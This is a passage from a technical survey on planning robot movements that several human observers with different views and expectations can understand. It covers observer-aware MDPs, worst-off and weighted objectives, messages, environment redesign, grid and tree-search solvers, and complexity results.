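People who saw the active schedule changed their minds and reached the right conclusion, which supports the idea that an observer's model can change within a single plan. The schedule that fitted people's initial expectations had the highest explicability score but left those who saw it with a false belief. On a standard workload questionnaire, the active schedule did better than the most profitable one (p = 0.016). The evidence that it did better than the schedule that fitted initial expectations was weaker (p = 0.064), and Hanni and Zhang counted this result as significant only because they had set the level at 0.10.

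The outcome also depends on the weight of the task cost. If payoff counts as negative cost, the active schedule has the highest combined value of the three only when one unit of payoff is worth between about 0.003 and 0.02 units of explicability. Below that range, the schedule that was explicable at the start has the highest value, and above it, the most profitable schedule does. These limits are calculated from the published payoffs and scores; Hanni and Zhang don't report them.

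The researchers asked participants for their beliefs after every step, but they had fixed each schedule in advance, so the answers never influenced where the taxi went next. A natural next step would be a planner that uses such answers to infer what kind of observer is watching and then changes its plan, but nobody seems to have published one for legible or explicable behavior.

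## Checking whether one plan can serve every observer

A planner that maximizes a combined objective always returns some plan, even if that plan leaves one person badly misinformed. A designer who needs everyone to understand the robot has to state how much understanding is enough, and then check whether any plan can provide it. A plan π serves every observer if

Iᵢ(π) ≥ mᵢ for every observer i, and C(π) ≤ C_max

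where mᵢ is the minimum score for observer i and C_max is the highest task cost the designer will accept. The minimums can differ between people, as the weights can, and each applies at the moment when that person has to decide what to do.

### A test in four steps

The following test is an inference from the objectives already described, not a published procedure.

1. Plan for each observer alone within the cost limit, ignoring everyone else. Her score under that plan is an upper bound, because no shared plan can give her more. If it is below her minimum, no plan can serve everyone.
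2. If all the upper bounds are high enough, look for the plan within the cost limit that makes the lowest score as high as possible. If the minimums differ, maximize the smallest margin, Iᵢ(π) − mᵢ.
3. Compare the result with the minimum, or the smallest margin with zero.
4. If the plan passes, use it. If it fails, change something other than the plan, or decide whose understanding to give up.

For the three paths that John and Mary might see, the upper bounds are 0.90 for John (path A) and 0.95 for Mary (path C). The lower of their two scores is highest on path B, at 0.60. If both need at least 0.60, path B works for both. If both need 0.70, the robot can serve either of them alone, but no path serves both. If both need 0.92, no path serves John, even if he is the only observer.

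The last two failures call for different responses. When John's upper bound is too low, leaving Mary out of the objective won't help him, so the designer has to look at his seat, the cost limit or the range of movements. When only the joint search fails, John's needs conflict with Mary's. A higher cost limit is worth trying in both cases, since a longer route may allow a movement that a shorter one doesn't.

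Passing the test is more conclusive than failing it. A plan that passes can be inspected, and it works if the observer models are right. A failure may only mean that the planner missed a better plan, as Faria's group planner probably did. If the same planner also computes the upper bounds, they may be too low, because they are only the best scores it found. Each observer's own best plan is again worth trying first, because it may already pass for everyone.

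### When an action helps everyone

If an observer has only two candidate goals, A and B, Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

b′(A) / b′(B) = [P(a | s, A) / P(a | s, B)] · [b(A) / b(B)]

The first fraction on the right doesn't contain the observer's prior, so each step shifts the beliefs of all observers who share a likelihood model in the same direction, as the step south did for both observers in the maze. A step that informs one of them therefore never misinforms another. They can still need different amounts of evidence, so the planner has to keep signaling until the most doubtful one is sure enough, and that may push the plan over the cost limit.

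With three goals, this agreement can fail. Suppose an action has a likelihood of 0.3 under the true goal, 0.6 under a second goal and 0.1 under a third. An observer with equal priors lowers her belief in the true goal from 0.33 to 0.30, because the action fits the second goal best and she considered that goal as likely as the true one. Another observer, with priors of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for the same goals, raises his belief in the true goal from 0.30 to 0.43. He mostly suspected the third goal, and the action is strong evidence against it.

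An action raises an observer's belief in the true goal exactly when its probability under that goal is higher than its average probability across all the goals, weighted by her beliefs. That average is 0.33 for the first observer and 0.21 for the second. The action's probability under the true goal is 0.3, so it lowers the first observer's belief in that goal and raises the second's.

An action can't lower any observer's belief in the true goal, whatever their prior, if no other candidate goal makes the action more probable than the true goal does. If another candidate does, the action will mislead anyone who suspects that candidate strongly enough. A designer can check this condition without knowing anyone's prior, which is useful when the observers are strangers.

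With two goals, some action always meets the condition, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to one under each goal. With three goals, there may be no such action. Suppose the robot is heading for the middle one of three tables and can steer left or right. Steering left has a probability of 0.5 if the goal is the middle table, 0.9 if it is the left table and 0.1 if it is the right table. For steering right, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 (these numbers are also invented). One observer starts with a belief of 0.3 in the middle table, 0.6 in the left and 0.1 in the right. Another has the left and right values swapped. If the robot steers left, the first observer's belief in the middle table falls to 0.21 and the second's rises to 0.50. If it then steers right with the same probabilities, both observers' beliefs in the middle table rise to 0.54. Either step taken first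 lowers one observer's belief, but the two steps together raise both, so the test has to apply to whole plans.

The unknown-model hypothesis M0 is also a candidate, so an observer considering two goals has three candidates. In the office example, the long detour is more probable under M0 than under coffee. Seeing it would raise the belief in coffee from 0.495 to 0.89 for a manager whose prior for M0 is 0.01, but lower it from 0.35 to 0.19 for a manager whose prior for M0 is 0.30. The first manager would learn the goal from the detour, while the second would conclude that she doesn't understand the robot.

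Sharing a likelihood model also means sharing β. Two observers who agree on how much effort each move wastes can still draw opposite conclusions if their β values differ. Suppose a robot can make three moves, which waste 1, 0 and 10 units of effort if its goal is A, and 0.5, 0 and 0 units if its goal is B. Both observers start undecided and see the robot make the first move. The one with β = 1 raises her belief in A to 0.54, and the one with β = 3 lowers hers to 0.32. The observer with β = 3 reacts mainly to the extra half unit the move wastes if the goal is A. The observer with β = 1 gives more weight to the robot having had two better moves if its goal was B but only one if it was A.

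### Other sources of conflict

**Different beliefs about which routes are open.** Suppose the robot is going to the table by the window along the main aisle. John knows that the side door is locked, but Mary thinks it is open and offers a shorter way to the table. If the goal is the window table, John expects the robot to take the main aisle with probability 0.9, and Mary with probability 0.2. If the goal is the counter, both give the main aisle 0.5. If they start out thinking the two goals equally likely, seeing the robot take the main aisle raises John's belief in the window table to 0.64 and lowers Mary's to 0.29. There are only two goals, but John and Mary no longer share a likelihood model.

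Under the all-or-nothing version of explicability that Sreedharan and colleagues discuss, no plan is explicable to both observers if they expect entirely different plans. The drivers who disagreed over whether a swerving car should signal are close to this case, since the car either signals or it doesn't.

A graded measure allows a limited compromise between two observers. Suppose d is the smallest distance between a plan one observer expects and a plan the other expects, and distances obey the triangle inequality (going through a third plan is never shorter). Then whatever plan the agent chooses, it is at least d/2 from every plan expected by at least one of the two observers. If d is 0.6 and the designer wants the chosen plan to be less than 0.3 from both observers' expectations, no plan can meet the requirement, and the designer can establish this before running the planner.

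**Overlapping views.** John and Mary may both see only the stretch of floor in front of the counter. From John's seat, a curve to the left clearly separates the robot's table from its neighbor. From Mary's seat, the two tables line up when the robot is on the left, so she needs a curve to the right. Suppose the left curve leaves John with a belief of 0.85 and Mary with 0.45, the right curve reverses these values, and a straight path gives both 0.55. The robot can't curve both ways on the same stretch, so the straight path gives the highest minimum belief of the three options, 0.55.

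### Why separate views can help

If John sees only the first half of the route and Mary only the second, the robot can curve left for him and then right for her. Both could then reach 0.85, although each sees less of the robot than before. As long as Mary doesn't draw conclusions from the robot's absence, the left curve can't mislead her, because she doesn't see it.

Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2021) had already identified both parts of this problem for a robot waiter: placing the clearest moments where observers can see them, and balancing several people with different perspectives. In a thesis proposal announced by the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, Taylor extends the idea and suggests prioritizing different observers at different points along the path so that all of them understand it better.

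This works only if the robot can be clear somewhere in each person's view. Taylor (2024), in *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, found that a robot often has to cross areas where no movement will single out its destination. Where other goals look more likely than the true one, Taylor recommends that the robot focus on not suggesting the wrong goal. If a guest sees only an area where no movement singles out the destination, the upper bound on how clear the robot can be to that guest is low, and the first step of the test will show this.

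A designer also cannot assume that people near each other understand the same things. In the restaurant study by Taylor and colleagues, paths made for one guest worked less well for other guests, and how well they worked depended more on what a guest could see than on where she sat relative to the intended guest. Two people who are side by side but face different directions therefore need separate models and separate upper bounds.

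### Choosing a path at random

A robot that chooses at random between paths A and C can give both observers a higher average score than the 0.60 that path B guarantees. If it takes A with probability 0.565 and C otherwise, John's average score is 0.565 × 0.90 + 0.435 × 0.30, or about 0.639, and Mary's is also about 0.639. A planner that maximizes the lowest average score would therefore choose this lottery.

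On any day, however, either Mary scores 0.40 or John scores 0.30. The lowest score in a single run averages 0.36, compared with 0.60 for B. If one misunderstanding can knock over a pitcher, the lottery shouldn't count as serving both, because a plan that was clear to Mary last week doesn't prevent an accident today. The lottery is easier to defend when the same people watch the robot every day and each misunderstanding only makes them hesitate for a moment.

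The lottery is also useful when no path passes. If both people need 0.70, always taking A would help only John, while the lottery would help each of them some of the time. Alternating between A and C would do the same without relying on chance. These scores assume that neither person expects the robot to vary its path, which may not hold after a few days.

A designer can introduce a lottery by accident, since planners that limit expected values often return randomized policies. To exclude lotteries, the designer has to apply the minimum to each run. If outcomes vary for other reasons, such as a slippery floor, there may be no policy that guarantees the minimum in every run. The designer can then require that everyone reach the minimum in, say, 95 percent of runs.

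### Adding a message

When movement alone isn't enough, the robot can say or display something. The 2024 model of Miura and Zilberstein extends the OAMDP with a set of messages, one of which is to send nothing. At each step the agent chooses a task action and a message together. The message can have a cost, but it doesn't change what happens in the world. If the action's possible results don't depend on the agent's type, the observer's belief becomes

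b′(θ) ∝ P(m | θ) · P(a | s, θ) · b(θ)

where m is the message. In their experiments, the observer assumes that the agent sends a true message with a probability of 0.4, a false one with 0.1 and none with 0.5. If two of the available messages fit a goal and two don't, each true one has a probability of 0.2 and each false one 0.05. One message therefore multiplies the odds of a goal that fits it, against a goal that doesn't, by four.

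The maze example has five goals, each with a color and a shape. The agent is going to C. Its moves to the northeast count against B and D but fit A, C and E equally well, so observers can't identify the goal from movement alone. A "green" message then counts against E and a "square" message against A, which leaves C.

Miura and Zilberstein emphasize that the agent waits to send "green" until the belief in D has dropped, because D is also green. But Bayes' rule gives the same final belief in either order, and with the numbers above, sending it at the start would already raise the belief in C from 0.20 to 0.29. Waiting makes more sense if messages should be used sparingly and later movement might make this one unnecessary.

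A message suits a mixed audience because it can meet the condition for helping everyone. If every goal fits the same number of messages, a true message is never more probable under a wrong goal than under the right one, so it can't lower belief in the right goal for anyone who interprets messages this way. Extending the result to several observers is an inference, since the model has only one. The condition can fail when some messages aren't available. Suppose the true goal fits both "green" and "square", while another goal fits only "green". The message "green" then has a probability of 0.2 under the true goal and 0.4 under the other, so someone who suspects the other goal becomes less confident in the true one.

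The choice of path still matters even with a message. If the scores for the three paths are beliefs at the moment of decision and the message multiplies both people's odds by four, path B with the message brings John to 0.88 and Mary to 0.86. Path A with the same message leaves Mary at 0.73. If both people need to reach 0.80, only path B with the message is enough.

Some doubts are very hard to settle through behavior. Miura and Zilberstein describe a robot arm that sorts food waste, diapers and bottles into bins but sometimes misses. When a diaper lands in the compost, the observer can't tell whether the arm missed or the robot classifies diapers as compostable. The robot can resolve this by announcing the intended bin beforehand.

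Their experiments, all in simulation, compared ways of searching for a plan, so they don't show how much messages add. They used 60 random mazes and 30 sorting problems, and in half of the mazes the planner was rewarded for hiding the goal. Choosing the message and the movement in separate stages improved the results for some problems, mainly in sorting, and rarely made them worse. In a real cafeteria, whether a message works also depends on who can perceive it. Taylor's thesis notes that communicating through movement is especially valuable where it is loud or people are busy with something else. In those conditions, a spoken message might reach John but not Mary.

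### Changing the surroundings

A designer can also change the room so that the robot's best plan makes sense to the people in it. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a restaurant where a robot carries food from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to pass between the tables, but it can't, so no plan it can carry out matches what they expect. It takes a longer route instead. Adding two barriers shows customers that the passage is closed, and they then expect the longer route.

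The planner chooses changes by minimizing a weighted sum of the behavior's inexplicability, the cost of the changes and the cost of the robot's plans. Customers may also get used to odd behavior. Each time the robot repeats a task, the planner multiplies the weight of their surprise by a factor γ, so over T repetitions the surprise counts

(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

times as much as it does the first time. With γ = 0.9, ten repetitions count as about 6.5 first surprises.

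In the restaurant, the planner could place a barrier at any of six passages. It placed none when the robot served each customer only once, because the surprise they would prevent did not justify adding them. It placed the two barriers for up to ten visits per customer.

More repetition doesn't always favor changing the surroundings. In a delivery problem, people wrongly believed that packages could go on and off a truck wherever the driver was. The changes required the driver to get out first, which added steps to the robot's plans. With 50 repetitions, the planner chose no changes at any of the weights that Kulkarni and colleagues tested, because the formula caps the total surprise at ten times the first surprise but counts the extra steps all 50 times.

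Across three standard planning domains, with 20 design problems in each, the changes lowered the average inexplicability score for a single round of tasks by 85, 59 and 29 percent. The robot's plan cost rose by about 10 percent in the first domain and 8 percent in the third. It stayed the same in the second because the changes there only removed moves that people had wrongly thought possible. The scores were computed, and no people judged the results.

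The model also assumes that everyone in the room has the same expectations, so it leaves out conflicts within a mixed audience. A barrier should still resolve a conflict about which routes are open. If John knows that the side door is locked and Mary thinks it is open, a visible chain across it gives both the same belief about the routes, and using the main aisle then makes sense to Mary too. A barrier can't resolve a disagreement among drivers about when a car should signal. For conflicts like that, the designer may have to announce a rule, and Kulkarni and colleagues note that some of their own changes would in practice mean notifying people. Sreedharan and colleagues similarly treat explanation as a way to change people's expectations when the agent can't conform to them.

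### Taking turns and setting priorities

If the robot can't inform John and Mary at the same time, it may still be able to inform one after the other when they have to decide at different times. In the middle-table example, the person who suspected the left table had a belief of 0.21 after the first step and 0.54 after the second. If she only has to act after the second step, her low belief after the first may do no harm. A designer who applied one deadline to everyone should therefore rerun the test with each person's own deadline before giving up on a shared plan.

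The last resort is to rank the observers. The planner first secures the minimum score for the person whose mistake would be most dangerous, then does what it can for the next. This is better than maximizing the first person's score. If Mary comes first and needs 0.60, both B and C are acceptable, but B is much better for John, at 0.65 compared with 0.30. A planner that maximized Mary's score would choose C, leaving John misinformed to give Mary more certainty than she needs.

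Once the designer has decided that someone won't understand the plan, the rest of the system should account for that. The robot could slow down near John or keep the pitcher out of his reach. This may be more efficient than another detour, and it protects John even if the robot's model of him is wrong.

### How people speak to a mixed audience

Human speakers face a related problem when their listeners know different things. *Mechanisms of Conversation* (Yoon, 2016) reports an experiment in which 20 groups of three students described abstract pictures. The speaker and one listener first went through the pictures five times and settled on short names, without the other listener. When the speaker later addressed both listeners, the descriptions were as long as those for the newcomer alone. *Aim Low* (Yoon and Brown-Schmidt, 2018) concludes that speakers adapt to the least knowledgeable listener,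 a strategy that resembles the worst-off objective.

With larger audiences, speakers compromised more. In groups of three listeners, descriptions were shorter when two listeners knew the names and one didn't than when one knew them and two didn't. Speakers also hesitated or added to their descriptions less often in the first case (56 percent of the time, compared with 65). The worst-off objective would produce the same description for newcomers in both cases, so this looks more like a weighted sum. The weights still seem to favor newcomers, because descriptions were much longer for three listeners with one newcomer among them than for one knowledgeable listener.

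In another of Yoon's experiments, the two listeners saw different screens. Speakers used their longest descriptions when the knowledgeable listener had to choose among confusingly similar pictures, even though the newcomer's task was easy. Yoon takes this as evidence against the idea that speakers aim for the least knowledgeable person. The result still fits the worst-off objective if the worst-off person is the one most likely to pick the wrong picture. Yoon and Brown-Schmidt, in *Contextual Integration in Multiparty Audience Design*, likewise find that speakers combine what listeners know with what is in front of them.

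With both listeners in the room, speakers also switched successfully between short descriptions for one and longer ones for the other. The presence of the listener they weren't addressing made no measurable difference. This suggests that they tracked what each listener knew separately, much as a planner needs a separate model for each observer.

A longer description helps the newcomer and takes a few extra seconds of the other listener's time, so the speaker mostly trades time for understanding. John and Mary's problem is harder because a movement that informs one of them can mislead the other. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people weigh an audience's needs than of what a robot should do when no movement suits everyone.

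## Computing the plan

After modeling John and Mary, choosing an objective and setting minimum scores, a designer still needs a program that finds the plan. Three paths are easy to compare, but a real robot has too many possible action sequences for any program to list. Value iteration, the standard method for Markov decision processes, avoids listing them, but it doesn't work for an OAMDP, where the reward depends on an observer's assumed belief. Researchers have therefore had to adapt or replace it.

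### Why ordinary value iteration fails

Value iteration gives each state s a value V(s), which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. It starts with rough values and improves them by applying this equation to every state, over and over:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. One value per state is enough only if the route to a state doesn't affect later rewards. In an OAMDP the route does affect them, because the observer's belief depends on it.

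Suppose a robot is at a junction. Its score will be Mary's final belief in its true goal minus 0.1 for each remaining step (all numbers are invented). It can go straight to the goal in two steps, which won't change her belief, or take a four-step detour that multiplies her odds on the true goal by nine. If her belief is still 0.5, the detour scores 0.50 and the straight route 0.30. If the robot's earlier movement has already raised her belief to 0.95, the straight route scores 0.75 and the detour only 0.59. A policy that depends only on the robot's position has to choose the same route in both cases.

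Methods for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) handle beliefs, but Miura and Zilberstein explain why most of them don't suit OAMDPs either. These methods represent the value of a belief as the highest of several linear functions, which requires a reward that is linear in the belief, and the negative distance used to reward legibility isn't. Solvers for interactive POMDPs would work, but they do extra computation to handle uncertainty about the observer that an OAMDP doesn't contain.

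### Planning over pairs of state and belief

The repair is to give a value to each pair of state and belief:

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a, b) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′, b′) ]

Here b′ is the observer's belief after using Bayes' rule to update b on seeing the agent take action a in state s and arrive in s′. The pair of state and belief contains everything relevant about the past, because Bayes' rule uses only the previous belief, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. In the example, "junction, 0.50" and "junction, 0.95" now have separate values and separate best actions. With several observers, each entry consists of a state and one belief per observer.

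There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a program can't store a value for each. A common solution is a regular grid, which keeps only the beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/m. The number m is the grid's resolution. JuliaHub's *Concepts*, a page of software documentation, gives a formula for the number of points with n candidate explanations:

(m + n − 1)! / (m! · (n − 1)!)

With three goals and a resolution of 10, the belief grid has 66 points. If each observer needs a separate belief, the planner has to consider every combination of the observers' grid points.

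| Candidate goals | One observer | Two observers | Three observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 121 | 1,331 |
| 3 | 66 | 4,356 | 287,496 |
| 5 | 1,001 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |

The planner needs a value for each of these combinations in every state. A robot with 500 possible positions and three candidate goals therefore needs 33,000 values for one observer and about 144 million for three. A finer grid, with a resolution of 20, gives three observers about 12.3 million combinations of beliefs for each robot position.

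### When observers can share one belief

Often the planner doesn't need a separate belief for each person. If observers have the same view and the same likelihood model and differ only in their priors, every action multiplies their odds by the same factors. The planner can track one reference belief c, which starts from any prior that gives every candidate a nonzero probability, and recover observer i's belief whenever it needs it:

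bᵢ,ₜ(θ) ∝ cₜ(θ) · bᵢ,₀(θ) / c₀(θ)

In the maze, the reference can be the observer whose belief in goal A rose from 0.50 to 0.62 after the step south. For the observer who started at 0.20, the formula gives 0.62 × 0.20 / 0.50, or about 0.25, for A and 0.38 × 0.80 / 0.50, or about 0.61, for B. Dividing the value for A by the sum of the two gives a belief in A of 0.29, the same result as updating that observer's belief directly.

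Three such observers with three goals need 66 grid points instead of 287,496, and thirty such observers would still need only 66. Observers who differ only in how much they doubt their own list can also share a belief, because the unknown-model hypothesis M0 is one of the candidates. Observers who see different parts of the floor or have different values of β generally can't share a belief, because the same action multiplies their odds by different factors. If two of three observers can share a belief, the grid has 66 × 66 = 4,356 combinations. The saving follows from Bayes' rule and isn't a result from the papers on OAMDPs.

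Sharing makes a coarse grid riskier when the priors are far apart. Suppose the reference belief in A starts at 0.50 and a skeptical observer's starts at 0.01. When the reference belief is 0.90, the skeptic's is only 0.08, but at the next grid point, 1.00, both are 1.00. Nearly all of the skeptic's change in belief happens between those two points, so the designer needs a finer grid there or a reference prior closer to the skeptic's.

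### Objectives that need more than beliefs

With a weighted sum, the planner can add up the observers' weighted rewards at each step and pass the total to any OAMDP solver. The worst-off objective, which maximizes the lowest score, is harder if each score builds up over time. Suppose John's beliefs at two moments are 0.9 and 0.3, and Mary's are 0.3 and 0.9. Both total 1.2, so the lower total is 1.2. But adding up the lower belief at each moment gives 0.6, and a step-by-step solver would maximize that sum instead. To maximize the lowest total, the planner has to include each observer's running total in the state. This is a good reason to score each person's belief at one moment of decision, because the planner then needs to add only a clock to the state.

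Planning for ranked observers requires another method. *Beyond Markov Decision Process with Scalar Markovian Rewards* (Miura, 2022) presents a search algorithm for problems with objectives in strict order of priority. It starts from the initial state and expands only the states on the best solution so far. In experiments, it could find an optimal policy faster than an earlier method based on linear programming.

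To secure only Mary's minimum score before turning to John, the designer can cap the first objective at that score. Miura developed the algorithm for ordinary rewards, so using it for observers would mean applying it to pairs of state and belief.

### How hard the problem is

Miura and Zilberstein also prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether an OAMDP with a Bayesian observer has a policy worth at least K over H steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves them all without exponential time in the worst case. Ordinary Markov decision processes take only polynomial time to solve.

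The proof that the problem is in PSPACE treats a policy's possible outcomes as a tree H levels deep. A program can search this tree one branch at a time, guessing the agent's action at each point, adding up the rewards and discarding each finished branch, so it never holds more than one branch in memory. A standard theorem shows that guessing doesn't take the problem outside PSPACE. The proof assumes that H isn't exponentially large and that the program can compute the reward in polynomial memory.

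To prove that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE, Miura and Zilberstein turn logical formulas into OAMDPs. For example, in the statement "for some x₁ and every x₂, x₁ or x₂ is true", the agent chooses whether x₁ is true, and x₂ is set at random. The physical state records only the latest choice, but the observer's belief keeps a record of earlier ones. The observer has a candidate explanation for each variable, and setting a variable to false permanently reduces the belief in its explanation to zero. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the recorded values make the formula true. If it chose "true" for x₁, it always receives the reward, and if it chose "false", it receives the reward half the time. A policy with an expected reward of 1 exists exactly when the original statement is true, so a program that solved every OAMDP could settle every statement of this kind.

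Miura and Zilberstein prove that even when outcomes are certain, finding the best stationary policy, which picks actions from the current state alone, is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly. In their proof, each appearance of a variable in a formula has its own decision state, and the reward uses the observer's belief to check that the agent gave the variable the same value every time.

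The problem should stay in PSPACE with several Bayesian observers, although this is an inference and not one of the paper's theorems. A program that walks through the tree has to store one belief per observer, so its memory grows only in proportion to the number of observers. If each observer has a minimum score, the program can also keep one running total per observer, at least for policies that don't choose at random. The problem can't become easier, because one observer is a special case, so it should remain PSPACE-complete. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of observers because the grid stores a value for every combination of beliefs. The tree walk stores almost nothing but takes more time.

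### Searching forward from the start

AO* and UCT, the two solvers in Miura and Zilberstein's experiments, search a graph in which the agent's choices alternate with chance outcomes. They can compute the observer's exact belief at any point from the history that led there, without using a grid.

AO* builds one part of this graph at a time:

1. Find the best partial plan in the part built so far.
2. Choose an outcome for which that plan has no next action yet, add the possible actions and estimate their values.
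3. Pass the new values back toward the start, which may make a different partial plan the best.
4. Stop when the best plan covers every outcome up to the horizon.

The result is optimal if the estimates never understate how well the agent can still do. Miura and Zilberstein found such estimates hard to construct for observer-aware behavior and used none. An estimate of zero is always safe when the reward is a negative distance, but it is too optimistic to rule out much.

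UCT runs many simulations from the start. At each point it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + C · √(2 · log N / N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, N is the number of earlier visits to that point, and N(a) is how often the simulations have tried a there. The second term favors rarely tried actions. When a simulation reaches a new point, UCT estimates the point's value by following a simple base policy from there. In these experiments, the base policy was the most efficient policy for the task. With enough simulations, UCT finds the best policy, but it isn't guaranteed to do so after any fixed number.

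Both solvers ran on the maze, the blocks and two versions of the crosswalk, with a limit of 60 minutes and 2 gigabytes of memory. In the crosswalk problems, the car has 31 positions and five speeds, and can change its speed by up to two units per step. The pedestrian has 11 positions and moves forward with a probability of 0.9 at each step. The car loses 1 point per step at its preferred speeds and 5 points at any other. A collision is possible only while the car is between positions 17 and 21 and the pedestrian is between 4 and 8. In the version where the crosswalk is farther from the pedestrian, the pedestrian's range is 7 to 10 instead.

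This model has 1,705 states, few enough for ordinary value iteration. But the car has up to five choices at each step and the pedestrian has two, so there can be 10 billion histories after ten steps. Miura and Zilberstein set β to 1 in the maze and the blocks problem but to 0.25 here, because the values differ much more.

AO* ran out of time or memory on some of the legible maze problems and on some of the crosswalk problems in which the observer is unsure whether the car is aware of the pedestrian. It did better on the blocks problems, where it could prune much of the search. UCT, with up to 100,000 simulations, improved on the efficient policy in every kind of problem except the explicable maze, where the efficient policy was already the best.

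Longer horizons generally made the problems harder. They did not for the crosswalk at an uncertain distance or the blocks problem that combines capability with explicability, because the agent could settle the observer's belief in the first few steps. The reported times exclude the time spent computing Q* for every state, action and type, which is necessary before the search begins when observers are Boltzmann. The researchers describe these results as initial and call for more rigorous tests.

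UCT should work well with several observers, since each simulated step only has to update a few more beliefs. Its base policy is a weakness, because simulations that continue with the efficient policy will underestimate the value of a movement that helps John and Mary only when another particular movement follows it, as in the middle-table example. Using the plans made for each observer alone as additional base policies might help. These points are inferences, since each experiment had only one observer.

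### Solving on a grid

Miura and colleagues developed their two grid algorithms to provide the guarantees that UCT lacks. *Grid-VI* is value iteration over states and grid beliefs. It repeatedly compares the actions for each combination by looking one step ahead, until the values converge. The updated belief usually falls between grid points, so grid methods estimate its value from the points around it.

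*Grid-RTDP* uses the same grid but updates only the combinations that look promising. It is based on real-time dynamic programming, which simulates runs from the start, follows the action that currently looks best and updates the values along the way. Optimistic initial estimates steer the runs away from combinations that can't be part of a good plan. Updating selectively should help more with several observers, because most of the 287,496 belief combinations in the earlier example would probably never occur.

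Miura and colleagues prove performance guarantees for both algorithms. They report that Grid-RTDP does about as well as the existing approach, which has no guarantees, when each must return the best plan it has found within a limited time. A designer therefore seems to lose little by choosing the solver with guarantees, at least in problems like theirs.

The grid comes from work on POMDPs. *Computationally Feasible Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* explains how to use one to compute upper and lower bounds on the optimal value, which together limit how much value the approximation can lose. Bonet's algorithm in *An ε-Optimal Grid-Based Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* gets within any chosen distance of the optimum, but the computation required grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space. This growth is less of a problem for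 an OAMDP, because its beliefs cover a few candidate explanations rather than every state of the world.

A grid works well if similar beliefs have similar values. *rho-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous epsilon-Optimal Value Functions* proves this for POMDPs with a finite horizon and a reward that changes gradually with the belief. The proof doesn't carry over directly to OAMDPs. In a POMDP, the agent's own belief gives the probability of each observation, so an observation that would change the belief sharply is improbable. In an OAMDP, the belief is the observer's, and the agent can choose an action the observer thought very unlikely, so a sharp change isn't necessarily improbable.

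Suppose an observer's belief in the true goal is 0.01 and the robot can take an action that multiplies the odds on that goal by 50 (invented numbers). The action raises the belief to 0.34. A grid with a resolution of 10 has points at 0 and 0.1. A belief of 0 can never rise, and a belief of 0.1 rises to 0.85, so interpolating between these results gives an estimate of only 0.08. The planner would therefore treat this observer as almost impossible to convince. The error is greatest for badly mistaken observers, who are often the ones the designer worries about most.

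### Leaving the history out

Faria takes a different approach in the policy-legible Markov decision problem (PoLMDP). In a motivating example, a warehouse robot has to fetch one item from a list. The most efficient route may lead past other items on the list, and a human partner will wonder why the robot didn't pick them up. The PoLMDP rewards both efficiency and clear actions, but its reward doesn't depend on the history, so standard methods can solve it. It also remains tractable when outcomes are uncertain.

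This differs from finding the best stationary policy in an OAMDP, which Miura and Zilberstein proved NP-hard. The PoLMDP simplifies both the reward and the policy. Faria compared it with an earlier legible Markov decision problem (L-MDP), varying the numbers of goals and states. Because the two frameworks define legibility differently, Faria measured both sets of policies by both definitions and also recorded the computing time.

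A reward that leaves out the history can't reflect how evidence builds up over several clear actions. Suppose the reward at each step is the belief that someone with equal priors would form from that action alone, which is one simple way to build such a reward. Every step south in the maze then earns 0.62, although an observer who has watched three such steps would have a belief of 0.80. At the junction, the robot would have to make the same choice whether Mary is undecided or nearly certain. Leaving out the history does help with a large audience, because each additional observer adds one term to the reward and nothing to the state.

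### Choosing among ready-made plans

When the outcome of every action is certain, a designer may not need a special solver. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström use standard planners that read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a common format for describing actions and goals. Their method uses a planner to generate k different plans that all reach the true goal. It scores each plan for legibility, subtracts γ times the plan's length (γ is not a discount here), and selects the plan with the highest result.

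To score a plan, they translate it into the model that the robot thinks the observer has of it. For each candidate goal, they then compute

R = cost of the best plan / cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions

If the best plan for a goal takes 10 actions and the best plan that includes what the observer has seen takes 12, R is 10/12, or 0.83. The probability of the observed actions under each goal rises exponentially with R. The method repeats this for every prefix of the plan and averages the results, with equal weights in the experiments.

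In a rescue example, a commander tracks a scout robot on a map that doesn't show obstacles. The most legible route avoids heading toward other rooms, even though this means crossing obstacles that only the robot has detected. The method scores legibility in the observer's model and cost in the robot's. It assumes that every plan the robot can carry out also has a valid description in the observer's model, so it doesn't cover plans that the observer considers impossible.

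Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten problems from each of nine standard planning domains, with four candidate goals per problem. The table shows some results for k = 200 and an observer who sees every action. Values for the chosen plan are relative to the most efficient one, so a length of 2 means twice as many actions.

| Domain | Legibility, γ = 0 | Length, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
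|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

How much a longer plan improves legibility depends heavily on the domain. In the campus domain, a plan 10 percent longer is about a third more legible, while in the grid domain even a plan 35 percent longer is almost no more legible. At γ = 0.1, the method chose a plan close to the most efficient one in every domain.

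They also simulated observers who miss some of what happens by dropping up to 80 percent of the actions and their details. In logistics, the gain in legibility shrank from 3.08 to 1.15, but in a kitchen domain it stayed at about 1.5. A designer can't easily tell in advance which domain a new task will resemble. All the scores come from the model. The paper's references end in 2020, so it doesn't compare the method with any OAMDP solver.

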